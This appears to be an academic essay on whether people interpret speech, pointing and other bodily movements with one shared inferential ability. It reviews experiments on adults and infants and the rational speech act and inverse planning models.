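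Suppose instead that the person is not communicating and walks to the second table to take an object herself. If she wants A and both tables are equally near, she has no reason to prefer either, so she goes to the second with probability 1/2. An observer then gives B the probability 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The turn is better evidence for B than the walk, because a speaker who wants A has a reason to avoid turning to the second table, since that would leave her listener unsure. This parallels Sperber and Wilson's claim that observers may draw extra conclusions from openly communicative behaviour, although in this model the extra conclusions come from a different utility and not from a different procedure.

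### How people interpreted the turn

Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed this scene to 231 adults in six online experiments run in March and May 2018. A cartoon animal stood between the two tables, which held unfamiliar objects, and turned to the table with two objects. Participants then clicked on the object they thought the animal wanted.

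The first experiment compared four kinds of request. In two, the animal said there was, for instance, a "dax" on the table and asked for it, either while looking at the table or while also pointing. In the other two, it looked or pointed in silence. Each participant saw all four kinds, so people might have carried an interpretation over from the spoken requests to the silent ones. Bohn and Frank therefore repeated the experiment with each participant seeing only one kind.

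The later experiments used spoken requests and changed what the animal knew or why it had turned. In one condition, a barrier hid the table with the single object. In another, that object appeared only after the animal had made its request. In the last three experiments, Bohn and Frank had something else cause the turn: a second animal appeared and said "hi", a bell rang, or a tornado lifted the first animal and set it down facing the second table. The single object then vanished before the first animal made its request, so the animal could no longer turn to it.

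| Experiment | Participants | Share choosing B when the speaker knew of both tables and chose to turn | Share choosing B in the altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 57 | 0.77 to 0.81 across the four kinds of request | None |
| 1B | 44 | 0.78 to 0.80 across the four kinds of request | None |
| 2 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.51 with the barrier; 0.45 when the object appeared later |
| 3A | 30 | 0.75 | 0.64 when another animal said "hi" |
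| 3B | 30 | 0.74 | 0.59 when a bell rang |
| 3C | 30 | 0.80 | 0.53 with the tornado |

In the first experiment, silent looking and silent pointing worked as well as the spoken requests, and the statistical comparisons moderately favoured no difference. The replication favoured no difference only weakly. It had about 11 people for each kind of request after 16 of the planned 60 participants did not provide valid data.

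Participants also took account of what the animal knew. When it could not have known about the single object, they chose B about as often as they would by guessing, and reliably less often than in the ordinary condition. The rate in the ordinary condition was unusually low in that experiment, at 0.67, which Bohn and Frank attribute to chance because the procedure had not changed. The result contrasts with Katsos and Kissine's card game, where a sizeable minority of adult responses ignored the speaker's view, though participants there also had to work out an implicature from her words.

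The evidence on intention is more mixed. Only the tornado produced a clear difference from the ordinary condition. The result with the second animal was inconclusive, and the result with the bell fell just short of a clear difference. The model predicts that all three would bring participants down to 1/2, since an animal that turns towards a noise would do so whatever it wanted. Bohn and Frank suggest that people may have thought the second animal was deliberately drawing attention to the table with the preferred toy. An animal that turns towards a bell still turns on purpose, and participants may have treated that turn as meaningful.

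These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether the model extends to looking and pointing, but their comparison of speech with gesture is a weaker test than it seems. Participants can't learn from an invented word which of two unfamiliar objects the animal wants. In all four kinds of request, almost all the evidence came from the animal's turn, so similar results were to be expected. A harder test would have the speaker identify a table by words alone in one condition and by gesture alone in another. Every condition, including the silent ones, also included a written line asking the participant to give the animal the toy it wanted, so nobody had to work out that the turn was part of a request. And because the animal always spoke in the experiments on knowledge and intention, Bohn and Frank didn't establish that the interpretation of silent gestures depends on these factors in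 the same way.

They acknowledge that they studied only one type of inference, in a convenience sample of English speakers, though earlier experiments had found related inferences from iconic gestures and drawings. Scores above one half don't establish that participants expected the animal to be informative. Someone who thinks it simply looks at any example of what it wants would give B a probability of 2/3, and might well click on B every time.

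### Pointing in order to help

In the two-table scene, the turn narrows down which object the speaker means, but much pointing does something else. For example, an experienced hunter points to a broken stick that her young companion has already noticed, and he realises that their prey has passed that way. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to motivate a model that treats pointing as an utterance whose utility comes from the help it gives.

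They call the model Smithian, after Adam Smith's account of empathy. To empathise in Smith's sense is to judge another person's situation with one's own knowledge, not to share his feelings about it. If a friend who sings badly is excited about performing, one worries on his behalf. In the model, the person who points predicts what her companion will do from his beliefs, but judges the outcome by her own:

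V(b_R | b_S) = Σₐ P(a | b_R) · E[U(a) | b_S]

Here b_R is the receiver's belief about the world and b_S is the signaller's. P(a | b_R) is the probability that he will take action a given what he believes, and E[U(a) | b_S] is how well she expects that action to turn out. The sum runs over everything he might do. The value of a pointing gesture u is the improvement it brings:

value(u) = V(b′_R | b_S) − V(b_R | b_S)

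where b′_R is his belief after she points. Jiang and colleagues then put this value into the speaker's equation in place of the logarithm of the listener's belief. The receiver interprets the gesture as before, by asking in which states of the world she would have chosen to point.

Their test was a hunting game in which a hit earned 100 points and a miss lost 100. Suppose a hunter can't tell whether a monster is above him or to his right, and would shoot upwards half the time. A guide who knows the monster is above values the hunter's current belief at zero, since hits and misses cancel out. If pointing would lead the hunter to shoot upwards nine times out of ten (both probabilities are illustrative), his new belief is worth 90 − 10 = 80, so the gesture is worth 80 too. If he was going to shoot upwards anyway, pointing is worth nothing. Making a true belief firmer has value here only if it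 improves what the hunter does, whereas in the ordinary speech model it always has some value.

In the game, the monster hid in one of three places, and the hunter could smell it with probability 0.85 from a neighbouring square and 0.15 from elsewhere. The guide could see everything, but could only choose whether to point at a smell the hunter had already noticed. Hunters who used the model to interpret the pointing scored higher than hunters who ignored it. They also scored higher than hunters who treated a point as a second whiff of the same smell, so the gain came from working out why the guide had pointed, not from extra data.

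Jiang and colleagues expected pointing to help most when each step carried a moderate penalty, and they found no significant difference at the lowest and highest penalties. However, the test of whether the benefit varied with the penalty was not significant. More importantly, all the players were simulated, and guide and hunter shared the same assumptions about pointing, so the results show that the reasoning can work, but not that people use it.

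To decide whether to point, the guide in the model has to predict the hunter's ordinary actions, so her communication uses a model of action planning. For the wide version of the shared-competence claim, this is a closer connection between communication and action than a similar formula would be. Jiang and colleagues chose this design, but if human pointing works this way, people who can't predict what someone will do should also struggle to decide what is worth pointing out to him.

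### Signals between partners who share the work

A partner's words can also depend on who is better placed to act. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, had students play a game with a computer-controlled partner on a grid containing five coloured shapes. Each student knew which shape was the target and could either walk to it or send the partner a single word naming a colour or a shape. The student earned 40 cents if either player reached the target, and each step cost 5 cents.

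Suppose the target is a circle close to the other player, but there is also a purple circle, so the word "circle" fits both. Yun and colleagues sometimes placed a barrier that made the purple circle a long walk for the other player. If the student had wanted the purple circle, the pair would have done better if she had fetched it herself. Because she sent a word instead, she probably means the circle on his side.

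This is reasoning about joint utility, the reward minus the cost of both players' steps. For example, if the purple circle is two steps from her and seven from him, the pair keeps 30 cents when she goes and 5 cents when he does. The inference again depends on an option she didn't take, but here the alternatives to a word include an ordinary action.

In the simpler layouts, the students used the word that this reasoning favours in 91 per cent of trials when the barrier was on the other player's side, and in 77 per cent when it was on their own. They also decided about 30 per cent faster when it was on the other player's side. In harder layouts, where they had to combine joint utility with reasoning about alternative words, the barrier's position did not significantly affect their choice of word, although they were still somewhat quicker when it was on the other player's side.

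The students relied on the word "circle" when the barrier was on the other player's side, but a simulated speaker based on the rational speech act model avoided it there. In the simpler layouts, the simulated speaker chose the favoured word in none of those trials and in 17.5 per cent of the rest. It assumed a listener who considered only the words, found both circles equally likely and might therefore take the long walk to the wrong one.

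The mismatch is more a problem for that listener than for the general approach. A listener who also considered when the speaker would rather walk could rule out the purple circle by the same Bayesian reasoning. Yun and colleagues leave such a model to future work. Their students' own earnings depended on how far either player walked, so their choices could reflect either concern for the team or self-interest combined with trust in an intelligent partner. Either way, the students considered the cost of walking when choosing their words, which suggests that people reason about language and practical action together.

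### One equation, several possible mechanisms

The same equation can describe inferences that people make in different ways. Goodman and Frank present the rational speech act model as an account of what a competent listener works out, and say that many different mental processes could produce that result. One listener might imagine the speaker's alternatives each time, while another might have learned from experience that people who look at a table usually want whatever is found only there. Both would choose B. The same person could also use the first method for speech and the second for gaze.

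Simple rules can also imitate inverse planning. Baker and colleagues considered the rule that an agent wants whatever she last moved towards. For many paths, this rule gives nearly the same answers as their full model, so they had to design detours and gaps to tell the two apart. The barrier and the tornado in the two-table experiments similarly make it hard to explain the results by a fixed habit of choosing the unusual object. However, a habit that applies only when the speaker can see both tables and turns freely would still fit the results.

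Average results can hide further differences between participants. *Article for November*, a blog commentary on probabilistic models of pragmatics, notes that these studies aim to predict how often a population makes each choice. If 75 per cent of answers are B, every participant may be 75 per cent confident in B and choose it with that probability, or three quarters of them may be certain of B and the rest may have misunderstood the task. Goodman and Frank report an experiment in which about 15 per cent of participants seemed to think more deeply than the others about how speaker and listener reason about each other.

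Researchers also have to decide which alternatives the speaker had, and the models don't explain how an observer would find them. In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) say that a key limitation of the rational speech act model is that it assumes a known and fixed set of utterances. The alternatives are four words in the blue-shapes game and two directions in the two-table scene. Outside such games, a listener uses his knowledge of the language to think of what else a speaker might have said, and the surroundings to think of where else she might have pointed, so two quite different abilities could supply the alternatives to the same formula.

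The exponential choice rule allows for random slips, but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, it leaves out other ways of being only approximately rational. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) keeps the Bayesian inference about goals but replaces the rule with an agent who plans only a limited way ahead and sometimes carries out her plan wrongly. The two models can agree about sensible behaviour but differ about what an observer should conclude from a mistake, so mistakes are more useful than successes for telling them apart.

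A stricter test of the narrow version would measure how strongly each person expects speakers to choose informative words, then use that value to predict how the same person interprets pointing. Bohn and Frank's repetition can't provide this test because it compared averages from separate groups. In their first experiment, each participant gave only two answers to each kind of request, which is too few to estimate anything about individuals with confidence.

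## How people recognise that an action is a message

The rational speech act model and the two-table experiments both assume that people already know a signal is a message. This assumption is usually safe for speech, because people seldom utter sentences except to communicate, but it isn't safe for bodily movement. Pomiechowska and Csibra (2022), in *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds*, give the example of lifting a cup. A person might do this to pour coffee into it, to check whether it is full, or to show a waiter that she wants a refill. The waiter has to recognise that the lift is a message before he can work out what it means.

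Recognising that an action is a message is the hardest test for the wide version of the shared-competence claim. People might use special cues, such as eye contact, to sort movements into messages and plain actions, and then interpret each kind by a different procedure. If the wide version is right, observers work out what the person is trying to achieve, and telling them something is one possible goal, so they need no separate sorting mechanism.

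### Movements with no practical purpose

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that observers recognise messages by ordinary goal inference. They call goals that concern the physical world, such as reaching a place or picking something up, "world-directed". They hypothesise that people expect a communicative movement to reveal quickly that it has no world-directed goal.

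A thumbs up is easy to recognise as a message because hardly any practical task requires that position of the hand. Royka and colleagues call such movements "rare", meaning that people seldom make them while pursuing practical goals. Inefficient movements aren't always rare in this sense, since people often take a wrong turning or walk round a hidden obstacle on their way somewhere. Repeating a movement is an easy way to make it rare, because moving a hand back and forth three times may achieve nothing practical.

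To quantify the idea, they adapted inverse planning:

p(W | a) ∝ Σ_g p(a | g) · p(g | W) · p(W)

Here a is the movement and W is the hypothesis that it has a world-directed goal. The sum runs over every goal the person might have, which in the experiments are the places she might be heading for. If no destination makes her path likely, the sum is small, and the model classifies the path as communicative.

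In the first experiment, 30 Americans watched 23 short videos of a white dot moving across a green background, and another 30 did so in a replication. The dot represented an anthropologist on an island, who was either carrying out tasks or communicating with a helicopter overhead. Participants rated how likely it was that she was communicating, from 1 to 7. Royka and colleagues first used a simple measure of rarity:

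r = 1 − (shortest distance / distance travelled)

A straight walk scores 0, a path four times longer than necessary scores 0.75, and a path that ends where it began scores 1. Ratings correlated with this measure at 0.80, and at 0.87 in the replication. In another experiment, which kept total distance constant, ratings rose with the number of times the dot retraced its path.

To test whether participants were considering the anthropologist's goals or just thought that loops and zigzags look like signals, Royka and colleagues showed some of the same paths with lakes close on either side, which gave her a practical reason to follow that route. The average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, and from 4.92 to 3.06 in the replication, with the largest drops for the rarest paths. Since the paths themselves hadn't changed, participants must have been considering why she took them. The same reasoning explains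 how someone can disguise an insult by scratching his eye with his middle finger. The scratch gives the movement a practical purpose, so he can deny that he meant anything by it. An earlier version of the work, *Movement as a message*, also found that judgements followed a movement's efficiency and not its visual complexity.

The full model's predictions correlated with ratings at 0.77. Participants rated paths that retraced themselves as more communicative than the model predicted, and paths that wandered around one quarter of the field as less communicative. Royka and colleagues suggest that people care how soon a path stops making practical sense, whereas the model's predictions used only the final probability. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they removed both kinds of path, but this only weakly supports their explanation, because removing the paths that fit worst tends to raise a correlation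 whatever the reason for the misfit.

Participants may also have chosen "communicating" because they couldn't think of anything else the anthropologist might be doing. To check, Royka and colleagues showed the videos to new participants without mentioning communication, and asked them to suggest an activity and rate how hard it was to think of one. In the first sample, difficulty was almost unrelated to rarity (correlation 0.10). In the replication, the correlation was 0.38 and its confidence interval excluded zero, but the effect was not significant in a regression. Most participants could evidently think of practical explanations for strange paths, but the difficulty of thinking of them may still have contributed to the ratings.

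### Hand movements in the United States and Bolivia

The later experiments used videos of a woman who paused while stirring a bowl and made a movement such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In the rare version, she made a similar movement where it could serve no purpose. In the repetitive version, she made the ordinary movement three times, and a fourth version combined both changes. The camera showed her only from the mouth down, so she couldn't signal with her eyes. American participants rated the rare and repetitive versions as more communicative. Other participants rated how weird or familiar the movements looked, but these ratings followed a different pattern.

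Royka and colleagues then tested the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, and residents of San Borja, the nearest town integrated into the market economy. Each participant saw an altered video beside the ordinary version and chose the one in which the woman was communicating.

| Group | Participants | Chose the rare version | Chose the repetitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
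| Tsimane', actor who avoided abrupt changes of speed | 120 | 56% | 63% |
| Tsimane', actor who moved naturally | 60 | 58% | 61% |
| San Borja | 40 | 61% | 76% |
| American students | 40 | 84% | 91% |

Every figure is reliably above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the Tsimane' preferred rare movements only slightly. Royka and colleagues suggest that the groups differ in their familiarity with experiments, and acknowledge that the groups may have understood the task differently.

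A further experiment produced clearer results by asking 59 Tsimane' and 59 American participants an indirect question, whether the woman was alone. When her movement was both rare and repetitive, the Tsimane' said someone else was in the room in 79 per cent of trials, and the Americans in 95 per cent. When it was ordinary, the Tsimane' said she was alone in 68 per cent of trials, and the Americans in 75 per cent. This is better evidence of a shared intuition, because the question did not mention communication. However, the practice videos had shown a woman pointing, as a sign that she had company, and another killing a fly, as something she might do alone. The analysis also left out 26 Tsimane' and 5 Americans who gave the same answer every time.

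When participants explained the movements in their own words, they again gave mostly communicative explanations for rare and repetitive ones (81 per cent among Americans and 62 per cent among the Tsimane'). These figures exclude answers that only described the movement or fitted no category, which made up more than a third of the American answers.

In all these experiments, the instructions or practice videos had already suggested that the person might be communicating. Without that suggestion, a pointless movement can have another explanation. Royka and colleagues note that when neither a practical goal nor a message is plausible, people tend to conclude that the person just wanted to make the movement, as a dancer might. They return to the communicative explanation if somebody is there to watch. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* adds that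 blatantly inefficient movements attract attention and look deliberate, which helps them work as signals but is also true of dance.

The model doesn't describe what a communicator would do. It measures only how badly practical goals explain a movement. A complete comparison would be

P(C | a) / P(W | a) = [P(a | C) / P(a | W)] · [P(C) / P(W)]

where C is the hypothesis that the person is communicating. Suppose a communicator would make a certain gesture one time in ten, and someone busy with a practical task one time in a hundred. If communication and practical action are equally likely beforehand, as the instructions for the dot videos implied, the observer should be 91 per cent confident that the gesture is a message. If only one movement in twenty is a message, his confidence should be just 34 per cent. (The figures are illustrative.)

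Eye contact or hearing one's own name could raise the prior probability P(C) before the gesture begins. These ostensive cues could therefore be evidence within a single inference rather than triggers for a special mechanism. Royka and colleagues likewise expect such cues and knowledge of conventional gestures to work together with goal inference.

### Signalling without wasted movement

People can also make their goals clear while taking an efficient route. In *Guiding Inference*, Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) had 80 Americans move a figure across a grid to one of three fruits. Some only had to reach their fruit. The others knew that future participants would watch each step and try to guess the fruit as quickly as possible. Across both groups, 604 of the 640 paths used the fewest possible moves. When several routes were equally short, participants with an audience tended to choose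 one that revealed their goal sooner.

For example, the target might be five squares to the right and three down, while another fruit is four squares straight down. The player can reach the target in eight moves whether she starts by going right or down. If we ignore the third fruit and assume that a player heading for the target without an audience starts either way equally often, an observer who sees a first move down gives the target a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3, because a player who wanted the other fruit would certainly have gone down. After a first move right, the probability is 1. Royka and colleagues applied an inverse planning model to the actual paths and found that it identified the target earlier when players had an audience.

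Roboticists distinguish predictable from legible motion. A movement is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect it, so p(a | g) is high. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early, so p(g | a) soon becomes high. The two first moves on the grid are equally predictable, but moving right is more legible.

Another 41 participants watched 24 of these paths and judged whether each player had been signalling. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the proportion of times the path had been taken by a player with an audience. So observers can suspect a signal even when no movement is wasted, although these participants knew that some of the players had been signalling.

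This is compatible with the idea that people recognise messages by their lack of practical purpose, because the players on the grid needed only an informative intention. It didn't matter whether observers realised that they were being helped. Royka and colleagues give a similar example of a man walking behind a stranger at night. He crosses the road earlier than he needs to so that she won't wonder whether he is following her, and he succeeds even if she never notices that he did it for her benefit. Someone who also wants an observer to recognise the signal has a harder task, since a person with no message might have taken the same efficient path. Wasted movement helps the observer recognise the signal.

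### Exaggerated movement in joint action

Often no efficient movement would make a person's goal clear soon enough, so people working together exaggerate their movements. In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) describe a volleyball player who exaggerates a movement to show her teammates that she will pass to the right. Similarly, one of two people carrying a table may push it in a certain direction to show where he means to put it down. Both are examples of sensorimotor communication. *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* describes a footballer whose kick moves the ball and also, through an exaggerated deviation, shows a teammate where the play is going.

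Such signals cost effort but reduce the partner's uncertainty. One can express this trade with the same kind of utility as the speaker has in the rational speech act model:

U(a, g) = log P(g | a) − C(a)

where C(a) is now the extra effort of the movement. Suppose the diner wants the left-hand bottle of two and has a helper beside her. The figures below are again illustrative, and both bottles are equally likely beforehand.

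| Movement | Likelihood if she wants the left bottle | Likelihood if she wants the right bottle | Probability that she wants the left bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reach in a wide arc to the left | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Waving three times in mid-air | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If the arc takes 0.2 units of extra effort, its utility is log 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.31, compared with log 0.6 = −0.51 for the direct reach, so she should exaggerate. She should reach directly if the extra effort exceeds about 0.4, or if only one bottle is on the table, so the helper already knows which one she wants. The arc is less predictable than the direct reach but more legible.

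The wave is unlikely under either goal, so the helper cannot interpret it by comparing the bottles. He must also consider that she may be trying to tell him something. In the 2022 study, Royka and colleagues suggest that one inferential system may handle both cases by working out whether an inefficient movement emphasises a practical intention or conveys a message. A volleyball player can also use her knowledge of what observers infer to deceive an opponent, by choosing a movement that makes the opponent confident of the wrong goal.

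Observers seem to allow for movement that would help a partner. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that 12-month-olds expect a person acting alone to be efficient, but not two people coordinating to reach a shared goal. One explanation it offers is that extra movement makes partners easier to predict. Adults also choose paths that minimise the pair's total effort rather than their own. On this explanation, infants would still judge whether an action is sensible, but would count its benefit to the partner. Alternatively, infants might stop expecting efficiency when two people act together because there is more to keep track of.

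Demonstrations involve the same trade. A person who takes the lid off a pen for her own use wants only to remove the lid. A person who shows somebody else how to do it also wants him to see which movements matter. Her objective changes from R(a), the practical value of the action, to

R(a) + λ · log P(g | a)

where g is what she wants him to learn and λ is how much she cares about his learning it. With λ = 0 she is simply doing the task. As λ rises, she accepts more effort or delay to make the demonstration clear.

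Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger based their grid task on *Showing versus doing*, by Ho and colleagues (2016), in which people moved through a grid to show observers where a reward was. Royka and colleagues report that these people used efficient routes and also added inefficient movements to remove ambiguity, as participants did in several other studies. They cite Trujillo and colleagues (2018), who took measurements with a motion-sensing camera, as part of the evidence that people exaggerate practical actions when they want to communicate and that observers use the exaggeration to recognise that intention.

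Demonstrations don't fit easily into a theory that first sorts movements into messages and practical actions. Someone who hammers in a nail to show an apprentice how to do it is both communicating and doing practical work. The 2022 experiments treated the two as mutually exclusive, which Royka and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### What infants take as a message

The infant evidence offers more support for separate mechanisms. Pomiechowska and Csibra showed 12-month-olds two unfamiliar objects on a screen. A hand pointed at one, and a voice said something like "A mize. Wow, a mize!" in the lilting style adults use with babies. The voice then asked about either the mize's location or a new word. In other experiments, the hand grasped the object instead.

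The researchers subtracted the time an infant spent looking at the other object from the time spent on the target, and divided by the total. A score of 1 means the infant looked only at the target, and −1 means the infant looked only at the other object. Each experiment had 16 infants.

| Order of events | Score for the word already heard | Score for a new word |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing, then the word | 0.34 | −0.29 |
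| Grasping, then the word | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The word, then grasping | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Pointing, then the word, then the objects change places behind a curtain | 0.06 | −0.18 |

After seeing someone point at an object, infants looked at that object when they heard the familiar word and at the other object when they heard the new word, as if they assumed that different words name different things. After a silent grasp, infants tended to look at the grasped object whichever word they heard, although during the naming they had attended to it as much as other infants had attended to the object pointed at. Infants connected the word with a grasped object only if they heard the voice before the hand appeared.

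Pomiechowska and Csibra conclude that infants have at least two kinds of mechanism for interpreting action. With one, an infant who notices an ostensive signal, such as baby talk, looks for what the message refers to. With the other, the infant looks for the goal of a practical action. They don't think the first requires any reasoning about what the communicator has in mind.

The effect of order is the most interesting part of their evidence. Infants heard the same words in the same lilting voice whether they saw the grasp first or second. An ideal Bayesian observer who combines a voice and a grasp should reach the same conclusion in either order. Pomiechowska and Csibra suggest that infants settle on an interpretation early and then don't revise it, or don't have time to. A switch between two procedures would have this effect, but so would a single inference that infants are slow to revise.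 The timing of the grasp also differed, because the hand held the object throughout the naming when the grasp came first but let go after two seconds when it came second. The samples were small, and the scores in the first row cover only the first second after the question, since the difference disappeared after that.

Ostension also affects how infants respond to pointing. In *What or where?* (2025), Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller had an experimenter point at one of two toys, swap them in full view and let 14-month-olds choose. When she had made eye contact, called the infant by name and used baby talk, infants tended to choose the toy that was now in the place she had pointed to. When she wore opaque sunglasses and spoke as she would to an adult, they chose either toy about equally often. Tauzin and colleagues argue that infants don't look for a relevant message in a point that isn't addressed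 to them. But the infants would also have chosen equally often if they sometimes took the point to mean the place and sometimes the toy. The two-year-olds in the rope experiment by Moore and colleagues understood deliberate pulls equally well without eye contact, so it isn't essential for every message, at least at that age.

Infants also seem to know what messages can bring about. Tauzin, Körtvélyesi and colleagues ran four experiments with 80 infants aged 13 months (*Infants' Expectations About the Kinds of Distal Effects Communicative Actions Can Induce*, 2025). The infants watched an animated shape chase six small balls into a corner, where a screen hid them. In one condition, the shape had earlier exchanged varying sequences of tones with a similar shape. In the other, a different-looking shape had repeated the same three clicks and got no response. The shape then made its sounds towards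 the hidden balls, and the screen came down.

In the first experiment, the balls had arranged themselves in two neat rows. Infants looked for 14.4 seconds on average after the repeated clicks and 10.6 after the varied tones, which suggests that they found an orderly response to mere clicks more surprising. In the second experiment, the balls had turned into cubes. This time infants looked longer after the tones, averaging 13.5 seconds, than after the clicks, averaging 9.6. Infants apparently expected a signal to change others' behaviour but not their physical form. Tauzin and colleagues conclude from all four experiments that infants expect communication to produce only intentional reactions in agents. They attribute this expectation to a specialised cognitive system.

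The reversal makes it unlikely that infants simply preferred one kind of sound. But a general ability to read goals could produce the same expectations. If an infant understands a signal as an attempt to change what others believe or want, she can expect them to line up but not to turn into cubes. The findings are better evidence for a special way of detecting communication, because infants couldn't tell from the efficiency of the shapes' movements that they were exchanging messages and had to rely on the turn-taking and the variety of tones. Since the two conditions also differed in the shapes' colour and appearance, the experiments can't show which cue mattered most.

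An earlier study, *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2018), used similar exchanges of sound and also argued for dedicated mechanisms. Infants aged 13 months watched an agent who was mistaken about where an object was. If the agent first exchanged varied signals with a partner who knew the right place, infants were surprised when the agent still searched the object's old location. They weren't surprised if the signals had all been identical. This suggests that infants not only detect a message but also expect it to correct the agent's false belief.

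### One inference or a separate detector

The lake experiment is the best evidence that goal inference helps adults detect messages. If they had responded only to repetition or odd shapes, they would have responded just as strongly when the lakes were there. Adults also don't need eye contact, since they identified communicative hand movements without seeing the woman's eyes.

These results don't establish that the same inference also works out what the message is. The main task in the 2022 studies was to judge whether someone was communicating, and in most of them participants didn't have to work out what she meant. The instructions for the hand videos presented her gestures as conventions of a distant place, so participants had little chance of guessing their meaning. A follower of Sperber and Wilson could accept all the findings and say that people use the dedicated comprehension procedure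 for any movement that ordinary goal reading can't explain.

Sensorimotor communication is harder to fit into this division of labour. The helper reads an exaggerated reach as both a practical action and a signal, and interprets the signal by working out which bottle would justify the extra movement. A single inference with a richer set of goals explains this more simply, although such a reach often involves only an informative intention. The infant studies make it plausible that detection begins with special cues, but they don't show that adults still depend on a separate mechanism.

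For adults, then, the wide version is well supported as an account of how people detect messages, but less so as an account of how they interpret them. A variation on the lake experiment could better separate the two explanations. The anthropologist could look up at the helicopter before some of her walks. If observers treat her look as one more piece of evidence in a single inference, lakes beside her path should still make a message seem less likely. If her look switches them to a separate procedure for messages, the lakes should make little or no difference once she has looked up.

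## Whether the abilities develop, vary and fail together

If people interpret speech and gesture with one ability, they should draw the same kinds of conclusion from both. Children should learn to draw a given conclusion from words and from gestures at about the same age. People who are good at interpreting one should tend to be good at interpreting the other, and an illness that damages the ability should affect both. These predictions may not hold exactly, because speech and gesture each also require some skills that the other doesn't.

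### The same inferences without words

Linguists distinguish several types of inference that listeners draw from sentences, partly by what happens to them when the sentence is negative.

| Type | Example | In a negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Implicature | "Some guests left" suggests that not all did | Usually disappears |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | "Anna has stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke | Survives: "Anna hasn't stopped smoking" takes it for granted too |
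| Supplement (a comment made in passing) | "Anna, who is a doctor, helped" | Survives: "Anna, who is a doctor, didn't help" |
| Homogeneity | "The guests left" means that all of them did | "The guests didn't leave" means that none of them did |

Tieu, Schlenker and Chemla (2019), in *Linguistic inferences without words*, investigated whether these patterns depend on words. About 100 people watched videos of sentences in which a gesture or an animation replaced some of the words, and judged how strongly various conclusions followed. Western Sydney University's *Paint me a picture* gives two examples, a mime of taking off one's glasses and a change of colour on a screen. Suppose a speaker says "Anna will not" and then mimes taking off a pair of glasses. A viewer who treats the mime like the words "take off her glasses" will conclude that Anna is wearing glasses, even though the sentence is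 negative.

All four types of inference appeared with gestures and with animations. Nobody had taught the participants which part of a mime's content the speaker was asserting and which she was taking for granted. Tieu and colleagues conclude that people divide up information this way using general mental processes that apply to both words and other material.

Romoli and Sudo refined the design to study homogeneity more closely. "The guests left" can pass as true when one guest is still there, if the exception doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. They found that unfamiliar gestures allow exceptions too, and that context affects how readily people accept those exceptions. The effect of context was more robust in positive sentences than in negative ones.

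Viewers might have silently translated each mime into words and then drawn the usual inference from the words. *Word learning tasks as a window into the triggering problem for presuppositions* addresses this possibility with an experiment in which people had to work out the meanings of words from animated scenes. They divided up these meanings in the same way as viewers of the mimes, though it is implausible that people understand a word by translating it into other words. Translation is therefore a less likely explanation of the gesture results, but this evidence is indirect because the participants were interpreting words.

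A more serious limitation is that the gestures in these experiments were part of sentences, which supplied the subject and the negation. The results therefore don't count against the theory that "some" is understood as "some but not all" because the grammar inserts a silent "only". The grammar could also insert "only" into a sentence that contains a gesture.

Drawings can convey an implicature without words. Grice illustrated his maxim about informativeness with a mechanic who needs four screws and expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. *The development of scalar implicatures* (Papafragou, 2023) describes experiments in which Papafragou and Alyssa Kampa tested whether people apply a similar standard to pictures. A character looks into two boxes, each holding a penguin and a pumpkin. She can see both objects in one box, but the pumpkin in the other is hidden from her. If she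 says "I see a penguin", she is probably talking about the box with the hidden pumpkin, because otherwise she would have mentioned both objects. In another version, she draws what she sees in one of the boxes, and participants decide which box she drew.

When the character spoke, four-year-olds chose the right box in 96 per cent of trials if she named both objects and in 69 per cent if she named only the penguin. Both figures are reliably above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and five-year-olds responded much like adults. With drawings, Kampa and Papafragou tested 25 four-year-olds, 25 five-year-olds and 25 adults. All three groups matched the drawing of both objects to the box she could see fully, but only the adults reliably matched the drawing of the penguin alone to the other box.

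Kampa and Papafragou suspected that the drawings' detail made it harder for the children to treat them as symbols. Young children often struggle to see an object both as a thing in its own right and as a symbol of something else. In experiments by the psychologist Judy DeLoache, children had to use a model of a room to find a toy in the real room. Playing with the model beforehand made this harder for three-year-olds, while putting it behind a screen helped younger children. When Kampa and Papafragou used simpler drawings, the five-year-olds succeeded, but the four-year-olds still did not.

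The adults' results show that the inference can be made from a picture, and the five-year-olds' improvement suggests that they already had the skill but the medium had made it harder to use. The four-year-olds might have found the medium harder still, or they might have learned the inference for speech and not yet applied it elsewhere. Even within speech, small changes to a task can greatly affect children's performance. Children aged five to seven failed Katsos and Kissine's card game, which also required them to combine an implicature with what the speaker could see.

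### When children understand speech and gesture

Children can use a pointing gesture to find a hidden toy soon after their first birthday. Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) played a hiding game with 60 children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. An adult pointed at the container that held the toy, or looked at it in a way that was plainly meant for the child. Children at all three ages used both cues to find the toy. Following the adult's finger or eyes would lead them only to a container, so Behne and colleagues argue that the children also understood that the adult was telling them where the toy was. By age two, a tendency to search wherever someone has drawn their attention can't fully explain children's success, because the children in the rope experiment by Moore and colleagues distinguished deliberate pulls from accidental ones.

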